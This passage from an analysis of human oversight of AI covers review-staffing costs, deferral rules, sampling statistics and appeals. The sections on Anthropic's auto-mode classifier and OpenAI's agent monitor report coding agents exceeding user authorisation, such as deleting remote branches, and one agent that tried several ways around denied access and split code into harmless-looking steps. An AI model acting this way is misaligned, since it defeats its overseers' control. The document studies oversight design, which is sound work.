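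The table compares results for better and worse filters. The costs assume $40 an hour and 30 productive hours in a 40-hour week, as before.

| False-alarm rate | Cases for people each day | Share that are harmful | Reviewers at work each day | Cost per harmful case flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400,900 | 1 in 445 | 5,570 | $1,980 |
| 0.4% | 40,900 | 1 in 45 | 570 | $202 |
| 0.04% | 4,900 | 1 in 5 | 68 | $24 |
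| 0% | 900 | All | 13 | $4 |

The other inputs affect staffing much less. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would add 90 cases a day, little more than one reviewer's work. Even if ten times as many conversations were harmful, the company would need only about 110 more reviewers. Most flagged conversations are false alarms because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one.

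The formula also gives the highest false-alarm rate that a given number of reviewers can handle. A company with 200 reviewers at work each day can review 14,400 cases, so in this example it can handle a false-alarm rate of up to 0.135%. If it says that human review is impossible, it should be able to state its false-alarm rate and what it has done to lower it.

A quick first look by a person can also reduce the work, but like every extra tier, it adds another point where harmful cases can be missed. Suppose junior reviewers spend 30 seconds on each of the 40,900 cases, clear 80% of the false alarms and pass on 90% of the harmful cases. The whole job then takes about 180 reviewers instead of 570, but the junior reviewers wrongly clear 90 harmful conversations a day.

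### When to send a case to a person

A company should send a case to a person when the expected cost of the software's error exceeds the cost of review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own errors. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, use a version of this rule that amounts to

r × C > R + (1 − a) × (p × M + (1 − p) × F)

Here r is the chance that the software's decision is wrong, p is the chance that the case is harmful, R is the cost of a review and a is the reviewer's accuracy. C is the loss if the software's decision is wrong. It equals M, the loss from a miss, if the software cleared the case, and F, the loss from a false alarm, if the software judged the case harmful.

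Suppose the software has cleared a conversation but gives it a 2% chance of being harmful. A miss would cost $1,000, wrongly acting against a harmless user would cost $50, and a review costs $4.44. Leaving the decision alone has an expected cost of 0.02 × $1,000, or $20. Sending the conversation to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time costs $4.44 plus 0.1 × ($20 + 0.98 × $50), or $11.34, so the company should pay for the review. With a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, the total is $25.14, so the company should leave the decision alone. The two options cost the same at an accuracy of about 77%.

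Yu and colleagues tested such rules on software that predicts whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They weighted a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" should therefore go to a person if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, but a prediction of "too warm" only if that chance is above 33%. A company that uses one cutoff for all uncertain cases will review too many of one type or too few of the other.

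#### How accurate the reviewer has to be

Review improves the accuracy of final decisions only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on the cases sent for review. In the river test, the software was right on 93.05% of the days sent for review, so the breakeven accuracy for reviewers was about 93%. Simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered the system's overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

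The breakeven of 0.93 is based on accuracy, which treats a missed warm day and a false alarm as equally bad. A company could use such a high figure to argue that its reviewers do more harm than good, but even reviewers who were right only 70% of the time saved money. Although overall accuracy fell to 84%, the daily cost fell from about 2.6 times the price of a review to about 1.6 times, because the reviewers caught most of the expensive misses and their many false alarms cost little.

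But making the software predict warm water more readily worked better than using those reviewers, bringing the daily cost down to about 0.6 without any human review. With perfect reviewers and the best rule for choosing cases, the cost was 0.42. Before a company credits human review with a saving, it should check how much of that saving it could get by adjusting the software.

The simplest rule, sending people the cases where the software was least confident, worked best. It beat a system that combined six kinds of warning sign, even though that system was slightly better at ranking which predictions were likely to be wrong. These results come from one task with simulated reviewers, who were equally likely to make mistakes on easy and hard cases. Real people probably do worse on the hard cases that software passes to them, so a company should measure its reviewers' accuracy on those cases.

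#### When a mixture is cheaper than people or software alone

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of finding the cheapest way to decide whether 10% or 20% of a large set of items have some property, with at most a 1% chance of error either way. An AI check was right 80% of the time, and a human check was always right but cost more. The method allowed either check alone, or a human check after the AI's answer was known.

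When a human check cost twice as much as an AI check, mixing the two saved nothing compared with using human checks alone. The mixture saved 20% when a human check cost five times as much, 36% at ten times and 21% at twenty times. At fifty times, AI checks alone cost the same as the mixture.

Human review of a chatbot may well cost more than fifty times as much as an AI check. If the AI check costs four cents, a $4.44 review costs 111 times as much. But Ham and colleagues' result applies to estimating an overall rate, where the errors of many AI checks can be averaged out if their accuracy is known. Averaging doesn't help decide whether a particular user is in danger. And if the AI's accuracy isn't already known, people have to judge the same items in a pilot to measure it.

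### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode shows how much a second look can reduce false alarms. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, most actions never reach the classifier. Fixed rules let the agent read files, run searches and edit files inside the user's project, where the user can review the changes later. The classifier checks the rest, such as shell commands and requests to websites.

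The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and blocks when the answer is unclear. If it flags an action, a second stage reviews the same information and reasons before deciding. Neither stage sees the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action allowed.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' work and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. In one case, an employee asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code), and it tried to delete the copies on a remote server. Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to send private data outside.

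| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Both stages are software. When they block an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, so control is mostly automatic, with a small human tier.

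Applying these error rates to the chatbot example gives a rough idea of the second stage's value, though a filter for conversations would have different rates. If people reviewed everything the first stage flagged, the company would need 11,800 reviewers at work to handle about 850,000 cases a day. The second stage cuts the number of reviewers to about 570 but misses another 104 harmful cases a day. Finding those cases with human reviewers would cost about $35,000 each, which is far too much to prevent a rude reply but could be well worth paying to prevent the loss of a company's database.

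An easier way to catch some of these misses may be to ask the user a direct question whenever an action is dangerous and the permission is vague. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. The tester study is a reason for caution about asking users directly, but they would see far fewer of these questions than ordinary permission prompts.

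The 17% miss rate is uncertain because the test included only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those.

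### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI uses software to select cases after the agent has acted. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), an AI model reads each session between OpenAI's employees and its coding agents, usually including the agent's private reasoning. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, the model classifies any suspicious behaviour by type and severity and alerts staff.

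In five months the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from employees testing the system. No real session received the highest severity rating. One person could have investigated all the alerts at half an hour each, while four hours each would have required about six people.

The alerts were useful. In one session, an agent that had been denied access tried several ways around the restriction and split a suspicious piece of code into smaller steps that looked harmless. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this behavior. Changing them made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

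The 1,000 alerts do not show how many problems the monitor missed. If every alert was correct, the monitor could have caught about 90% of 1,100 problems or 10% of 10,000, and investigators would have seen the same queue. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real work.

The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, which is one useful check. How much this proves depends on the number of reports, which IT Brief UK does not give. If there were only ten, a monitor that misses a quarter of all problems would have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. Employees also tend to report obvious problems, which are probably the easiest for software to catch.

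Less than 0.1% of sessions went unmonitored, mostly in unusual or local setups. Out of 30 million sessions, that is up to 30,000, or 30 times the number of alerts. They may include sessions where an agent causes trouble in an unusual setup.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Cancer screening provides better evidence about misses, because many cancers that doctors overlook cause symptoms later. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software sorted mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

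In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas in examinations scored 8 or more. The table combines results from *Augmentation or erosion?*, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

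| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. There were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

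So radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no sign that more were missed. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm. If some of the extra cancers were of that kind, the AI group's advantage in the share of cancers found is partly misleading.

MASAI also differs from most designs that AI companies propose. A radiologist still read every examination, and the trial saved work by dropping most of the second readings. A company that has no human reader for most of its cases can't cite the trial as evidence that software can safely clear them alone. The trial is much better evidence for using software to decide which cases need a second reviewer.

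### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo's driverless cars ask people for help in confusing situations. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The assistants answer a car's questions rather than watching it continuously, and the car can accept or reject their advice.

Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 390 employees working 30 hours a week. Watching every vehicle continuously would take 3,000 people on duty at a time, which would require about 16,800 employees. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, so its assistants had at most 1.8 minutes of working time per ride, including time waiting for a request.

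Those figures are the best available guide to how often the cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies in the senator's investigation, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often this happens. The staffing ratio may be out of date. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to calculate that Waymo was providing about 357,000 rides a week in California alone by September.

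This kind of escalation takes few resources partly because a car can often wait. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles are designed to enter a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they can't contact an assistant in time. A company that builds AI agents could similarly make them pause for review before an irreversible step, so that a slow reviewer delays the work instead of causing an accident.

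A self-driving car that doesn't detect a problem won't request help, and the human assistant who responds to a request can be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The car could have rejected that information.

### How tiers fail

A filter can miss harmful cases for years without anyone noticing, because reviewers never see the cases it clears. Tests often hide this problem by using cases that somebody has already caught. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the software used in MASAI, using Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share was about 45% in both versions. A hospital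 that tested the update only on cancers it had already found would have seen a clear improvement, without learning that results for the missed cancers were about the same. An AI company that tests its filter only on past incidents can make the same mistake, so it also needs random checks of unflagged cases.

Filters can also get worse when conditions change. When Yu and colleagues moved their river software to ten new stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A rule based on the software's own confidence sent only 8% to 36% of days to a person, because the software often reported high confidence in wrong answers. A separate check compared the new data with the training data and flagged every day at every station. This warning was correct, but it meant people had to review everything. On the original river, the confidence rule had sent 31% of cases to a person. A company that staffed for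 that share would suddenly need about three times as many reviewers.

For an AI company, each new model is a change of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company should therefore retest its filter whenever it updates the model the filter monitors, and keep extra reviewers available for the following weeks.

Poor performance can also go unnoticed in ordinary use. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the model, it scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random scoring.

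Managers may also move the threshold to suit the number of staff, as U.S. Bank did. A below-threshold test can expose this, and so can the deferral rule. If the reviewer is perfect, the rule is to review a cleared case whenever the chance of harm is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. If a review costs $4.44 and the company reviews only cases with at least a 10% chance of harm, it is acting as if a miss costs about $44. That may be reasonable for a wrong refund, but it is too low for a threat of violence. The calculation works only if the software's scores are accurate probabilities.

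Automation bias can also lead reviewers to confirm wrong flags. Where people still see cases that the software did not flag, as in MASAI, the missing flag may reassure them. The review found that readers became much less accurate when the AI had missed a cancer. It also describes a study of doctors who had begun using AI to spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before the AI arrived to 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared these two periods, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

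Reviewers tend to miss more harmful cases when most flags are wrong, because harmful cases are then rare in the queue. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a reviewer in the chatbot example sees about 44 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If the filter catches 90% of harmful cases and reviewers recognise 70% of those they receive, the whole system catches only 63%. A lower false-alarm rate would probably raise the reviewers' 70% as well as save money.

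## Designing sampled review, where people check a random share

Sampled review covers the cases that reviewers don't see in a tiered design. People check a random share of all cases, including those the software cleared, and use the results to estimate how often the system makes mistakes. Supervisors do a loose version of this when they listen to a few calls. Sampling just below a threshold applies the same idea to one band of scores.

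This is the hardest kind of oversight to call unscalable, because the work hardly grows with traffic.

### Why traffic hardly matters

If people check n random cases out of N and find a share p with errors, the true rate will usually (95% of the time) lie within this margin of p:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n × (1 − n ÷ N))

The total N appears only in the last bracket, which is close to 1 whenever the sample is a small part of the total. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 chats and find errors in 2% of them. The margin of error is 0.55 percentage points if the chatbot had 10,000 chats in total, and 0.61 points if it had ten million or ten billion.

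Growth does add work if it brings new languages or products. A firm that wants a separate estimate for each of 20 languages needs 20 samples.

### The rule of three

Sometimes reviewers find no errors at all, which doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is p, each random case has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

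(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators rely on it when no one in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

To rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000, a firm must therefore review about 30,000 cases and find no errors. At two minutes per case, the review would take 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 33 reviewers. At the wages assumed earlier, it would cost about $53,000.

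Measuring a rate precisely takes much more work than showing that it is below a limit. For a 1% rate, "within a fifth" in the table means between 0.8% and 1.2%.

| Error rate | Cases to measure it within a fifth | Hours | Clean cases to rule out a higher rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 61 | 60 | 2 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 317 | 300 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96,000 | 3,200 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 | 32,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |

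A system is likely to pass the smaller test, which allows no errors, only if its true error rate is well below the limit. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, a sample of 30,000 cases has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. One error raises the upper bound from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the firm would then need about 47,000 cases. It should choose the sample size beforehand, because a firm that keeps sampling until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck. Some statistical methods stay valid however often somebody checks the results, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026).

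The sample size depends on traffic if a firm limits the number of harmful conversations instead of the error rate. With ten million conversations a day, a limit of 1,000 harmful ones means ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 sampled conversations with no harm found. If traffic grows tenfold and the limit stays at 1,000, the firm needs 300,000.

#### What counts as a case

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random from a set of 20,000. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. Because the clinicians found no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that Ash failed to give needed resources in at most 0.5% of all conversations.

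Only 1% of the conversations, six in all, were with people at risk, and the rest gave Ash no chance to fail in this way. Ash succeeded in all six, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% among people at risk. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 at-risk conversations, and a random sample would need about 30,000 conversations to include that many.

An AI judge also searched all 20,000 conversations, and clinicians checked those it flagged that Ash's safety software had missed. They found three conversations about self-harm in which Ash gave no crisis resources. The random sample of 600 had only about a 9% chance of including any of the three. A firm looking for rare failures should therefore use a search to find them and a random sample to check what the search overlooks. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, so it would be worth having outside researchers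 repeat the study.

#### Reviewers who miss errors

The rule of three works only if reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only a share r, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (r × n). Reviewers who catch 70% of errors need about 43,000 clean cases to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. Reviewers who catch only 14%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, would need 220,000.

A sample can come back clean because the product is safe or because the reviewers missed its problems, so inattentive reviewers make a product look safer than it is. A firm that reports a clean sample should also report r, the share of problems its reviewers catch, which it can measure with a seeded test that plants known problems among the items they review.

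Having two people read every sampled case takes more work than having one person read a larger sample. If each reviewer independently catches 70% of problems, two together catch 91% and need only 33,000 clean cases, but that takes 66,000 readings, compared with 43,000 for a single reviewer. A second reading of part of the sample is enough to show how often reviewers disagree.

### Sampling risky cases more heavily

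A purely random sample consists mostly of harmless cases. In stratified sampling, a firm divides cases into groups, usually by a risk score, and takes a random sample from each. It then multiplies each group's error rate by its size.

Suppose a shop's chatbot has a million conversations a month.

| Risk group | Conversations | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 500 | 100 | 4,000 |
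| Medium | 180,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 3,600 |
| Low | 800,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 800 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 3,500 | 122 | 8,400 |

The estimated error rate is 0.84%, give or take 0.2 points. A plain random sample would need about 7,700 conversations to be as precise. The weighting is essential because the unweighted rate, 122 errors in 3,500 checks, is 3.5%, about four times the weighted estimate.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that an inaccurate risk score makes the method less efficient but cannot bias the result, because people still judge the sampled cases. In their simulation with online comments, grouping the comments well saved up to half the human labels. They recommend checking a few cases in each group first to decide how to divide the remaining checks.

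Dividing checks badly among groups of answers can make an audit less accurate. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped an AI model's exam answers by the model's confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error was 2.5 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, but 4.6 points when they took the same number from every group, because too many checks went to tiny groups.

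Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. A post is more likely to enter the sample if it has many views or a high risk score (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Pinterest then weights each sampled post by one divided by its chance of selection. At the same labelling budget, using the risk score put 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking posts into the sample. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy area, out of billions of views. An AI model does most of the labelling, and people check a random part of it.

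Stratification helps much less with rare harm in the large group that software labels safe. In the earlier example of a chatbot with ten million conversations a day, the filter clears about 9.96 million. If people check 30,000 of those and find nothing harmful, there could still be almost 1,000 harmful ones a day, more than the 900 that the filter catches. The filter could be missing anywhere from none to just over half of all harmful conversations. To show that it misses less than 20%, people would need to check about 130,000 cleared conversations and find nothing harmful.

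### Combining many AI judgments with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses people to measure an AI judge's bias and then subtracts it:

estimate = AI's rate on all cases − (AI's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge reads 100,000 chats and marks 3.0% as errors. People read a random 1,000 of those chats and mark 2.5% as errors, while the AI marked 3.2% of the same 1,000. The AI overstated the rate in the sample by 0.7 points, and subtracting that from 3.0% gives a corrected estimate of 2.3% for all the chats.

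The margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the AI–human differences ÷ n + variance of the AI's verdicts ÷ N)

where n is the 1,000 chats that people read and N is the 100,000. If the AI and the people disagreed on 13 chats, the first variance is about 0.013, the second is 0.029, and the margin is 0.7 points. The human verdicts alone would give a margin of 1.0, and people would have to read about 1,800 chats to match the combined estimate. If they had disagreed on 27 chats, however, the combined margin would also be 1.0 and the AI would have saved nothing. A later version of the method gives the AI less weight when it is a poor guide.

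The correction makes the estimate valid even if the AI judge is bad, as long as people's verdicts are right and their sample is random. A better judge only narrows the margin of error.

Amazon has used the method in a search system. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) combined 100 human labels, which took experts two hours, with 8,400 AI judgments to rank three versions of the system. A live test with customers confirmed the ranking. The AI judgments alone were not enough to distinguish the versions. However, adding more AI judgments eventually stops helping. On a public dataset with 30 human labels, 60,000 AI judgments were hardly better than 3,000.

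Correcting an AI judge's verdicts may not reduce the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues tested a related correction on 56 pairs of AI models, with one model in each pair judging the other's exam answers. Even under ideal assumptions, the correction needed fewer human labels than ordinary random sampling in only six pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as random sampling. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge could be right most of the time by accepting nearly every answer.

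Firms also need fresh human labels when the product changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a comparison in which reusing one model's correction for another made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) explains that using the AI judge to choose between versions of a product favours versions whose errors the judge misses, so the judge's scores can improve while the product gets worse.

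### Checking part of each case

A firm can also save time by checking part of each case, such as one figure in a financial report. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, October 2026) tested this with an AI reviewer. The reviewer checked short briefs containing nine figures from company accounts, and could look up one line of the accounts at a time. Some briefs had one wrong figure planted in them.

The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. One well-chosen lookup was therefore about twice as useful as a random one. But when the reviewer could decide how much to check, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of 120 reviews. It switched from one to the other when the stated error rate rose from 2% to 5%.

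The reviewer also relied too heavily on the error rate it was given. When Lijo told it that 3% of briefs contained errors, but the true rate was 30%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when Lijo gave it the true rate. Asking it to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped.

The experiment tested one AI model and no people, and its instructions stated the cost of a lookup and of a missed error. Even so, it gives a firm that uses AI reviewers good reason to set the number of checks itself and to leave its estimate of the error rate out of the reviewers' instructions.

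### Where random samples fail

Sampling doesn't protect people whose cases reviewers never read. If 1,000 of ten million conversations are harmful and reviewers read a random 30,000, they will see about three of the harmful ones. They may discover a fault that would have harmed thousands of others later, but the people in the other 997 conversations get no help unless somebody uses the finding to trace them.

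Sampled review is also nearly useless against very rare disasters. A sample of 30,000 cases has a 0.03% chance of containing an event that happens once in 100 million cases. To rule out a higher rate than that, reviewers would have to check 300 million cases and find no such event, which would take about 6,400 people a year. An agent that can delete a customer's database therefore needs a safeguard that applies before it acts, either limits on what it can do or an approval gate.

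A sample that the firm chooses is weak evidence. The firm might leave out, perhaps unintentionally, deleted chats, sessions that crashed or a language its reviewers can't read. An auditor can prevent this by drawing random numbers only after the firm has fixed a complete list of cases. The auditor should also choose the measure in advance, since Wei and colleagues warn that a platform could otherwise report whichever kind of accuracy suits it best.

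### Privacy when staff read random chats

Unlike someone who appeals, a person in a random sample has not asked for a review and has probably done nothing to attract attention. But sampling can affect relatively few people. If a chatbot has 300 million conversations a month and reviewers read 30,000 of them, each conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection.

Asking users for consent is the most respectful approach, but it can bias the estimate. If 60% of users agree, and errors appear in 1% of their chats and 2% of everyone else's, the estimate will be about 1% when the true rate is 1.4%. To check for this bias, the firm can compare the software's risk scores for the two groups without anyone reading the chats. If the scores differ a lot, the firm shouldn't apply the result to everyone. It should also ask for this consent separately from permission to train models, because some users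 may accept a safety check but object to training.

Firms can make human review less intrusive. At Amazon, Divekar's team removed personal details from search queries before people or AI judges saw them. Pinterest keeps its samples in tables with restricted access and deletes them after a set time. A firm can also show reviewers only the relevant part of a chat, block them from copying it and record who opened it. Stratified and prediction-powered estimates reduce how much people must read to reach the same precision.

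Hiding too much of a chat to protect privacy can make errors impossible to recognise. A reviewer who sees only one reply may not notice that the chatbot contradicted what the customer said ten minutes earlier. Planting the same errors in full and shortened chats would show how much less accurate reviewers are with the shortened ones.

The firm must also decide what happens when a reviewer finds someone in danger. Pinterest uses its labels only for measurement, not to act against posts or users. That is a good way to reassure users, but a firm would struggle to defend ignoring a suicide plan that its reviewer had read. A sensible rule is to escalate only serious and immediate danger, and to tell users about that exception when asking for their consent.

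### A sampling plan for a firm

The chatbot of the shop in the earlier example has a million conversations a month, and the shop and an auditor have agreed that at most 1% of them may contain an error. The auditor could give the shop the following plan.

1. **Population.** List every conversation from the month, including abandoned and deleted ones, and check the total against server logs. Count conversations, not messages. If privacy rules exclude some, report how many.
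2. **Strata.** Divide the list into high, medium and low risk by the software's score. Put conversations without a score in a group of their own, and take extra samples from any language that needs its own estimate.
3. **Sample size.** Check 500, 1,000 and 2,000 conversations from the three groups. The auditor draws them at random after the shop has fixed the list.
4. **Blind double review.** Hide the software's score and verdict from reviewers. A second reviewer rereads every conversation marked as an error and a random tenth of the others, without knowing the first reviewer's decision. A specialist settles disagreements. Mix in 100 planted errors to measure how many the first reviewers catch.
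5. **Reporting.** Publish the counts for each group, the weighted estimate with its margin, and the share of planted errors caught. Include the instructions to reviewers and to any AI judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of AI note-taking software in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%.
6. **Trigger.** Continue as before if the whole range of the estimate is below 1%. If the range includes 1%, draw a second sample of the same size, with a slightly wider margin to allow for the second look. If the whole range is above 1%, people review every high-risk conversation until the shop has fixed the fault. A single error from an agreed list of severe ones, such as revealing another customer's address, has the same effect.

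The plan takes about 135 hours a month, roughly the work of one full-time reviewer. If the results match the earlier table and reviewers catch 80 of the 100 planted errors, the 0.84% estimate rises to 1.05%. The range is then roughly 0.8% to 1.3%, so the shop has to draw the second sample.

If the whole range from that sample is above 1%, reviewing all 20,000 high-risk conversations would take about five people and catch around 4,000 errors a month. Reviewing all one million conversations would take more than 250 people.

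## Appeals, correction and repair after harm

Appeals and remediation can reach people a random sample misses. They also need much less labour than approving every decision, because staff review a decision only after someone disputes it or the firm finds a fault.

reviewers = decisions × share refused × share of those who appeal × minutes per appeal ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

Suppose a company's AI decides ten million customer requests a month and refuses 2% of them, or 200,000. If 5% of those customers appeal, people have 10,000 cases to review. If each review takes 20 minutes, and the 30% of appeals that succeed take another ten minutes each to put right, the work comes to about 3,800 hours a month. That would take 30 reviewers, each with 130 productive hours a month. If people made all ten million decisions at 20 minutes each, the company would need more than 25,000 reviewers.

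| Refused customers who appeal | Appeals a month | Reviewers | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 3 | $20,000 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 30 | $204,000 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 118 | $818,000 |
| 100% | 200,000 | 590 | $4.1 million |

The last row shows the maximum cost if customers can appeal each decision only once. AI assistants make appeals easy to write, so appeal rates may well rise, but even if every refused customer appealed, the reviews would cost 41 cents per original decision. A company that already hears appeals, as OpenAI says it does for banned accounts, can replace these guesses with its own figures.

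### Why a low appeal rate proves little

The company in this example could cut its review team from 30 to three by hiding the appeal form so well that only a tenth as many customers used it. It could then report that 99.5% of the customers it refused had not appealed. Each month, 2,700 people who would have won an appeal would get nothing.

Something similar happened at Cash App, a payment app owned by the American company Block. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Block set up an appeals process for closed and frozen accounts in about 2021 but did not tell those customers about it. Until February 2021, the phone number on its cards led to a recording. Some customers searched online for a working number and reached fraudsters who had posted fake ones. People who wrote in could get a template reply that closed their case without addressing it. Block also cleared old cases from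 its queue by asking customers whether they still had a problem. It agreed to the order without admitting or denying these findings.

Block's "win rate" for disputed transfers was misleading for a similar reason. For years Block told many customers to dispute transfers through their banks, then challenged at least 75% of those disputes without checking whether the customer had authorised the transfer. Block nearly always gave in when a bank persisted, but persisting took time and money, and some banks didn't bother. The win rate was the share of disputes Block avoided paying, which was 25% to 36% from 2019 to 2022.

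Customers also stay silent for reasons unrelated to a firm's tactics. They may not know that software made the decision, or may think a $12 refund isn't worth an evening's work. The success rate of appeals, about 30% on platforms in the EU, doesn't cover their cases.

The company can test fairly cheaply whether its usual appeals route keeps out good cases by putting a one-click appeal in the notices it sends to 5,000 randomly chosen customers. If 15% of them appeal instead of 5%, and they win as often as customers using the usual route, that route has been keeping out good cases. If nearly all the extra appeals fail, the usual route was probably adequate.

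It can also have people review a random 500 of the 190,000 refusals that nobody appealed. If 40 of those were wrong, about 15,000 customers a month (give or take 4,500) would be receiving a wrong decision and not appealing, compared with 3,000 whose appeals succeed. Appeals would then be correcting about one error in six.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that the article prohibits these decisions, so people do not have to invoke it first. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least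 offer "the right to obtain human intervention" and let the person contest the decision.

The article has no exception for firms with too many cases. A firm that cannot staff the reviews can have people make the original decisions, or it can stop offering the service that depends on automated decisions.

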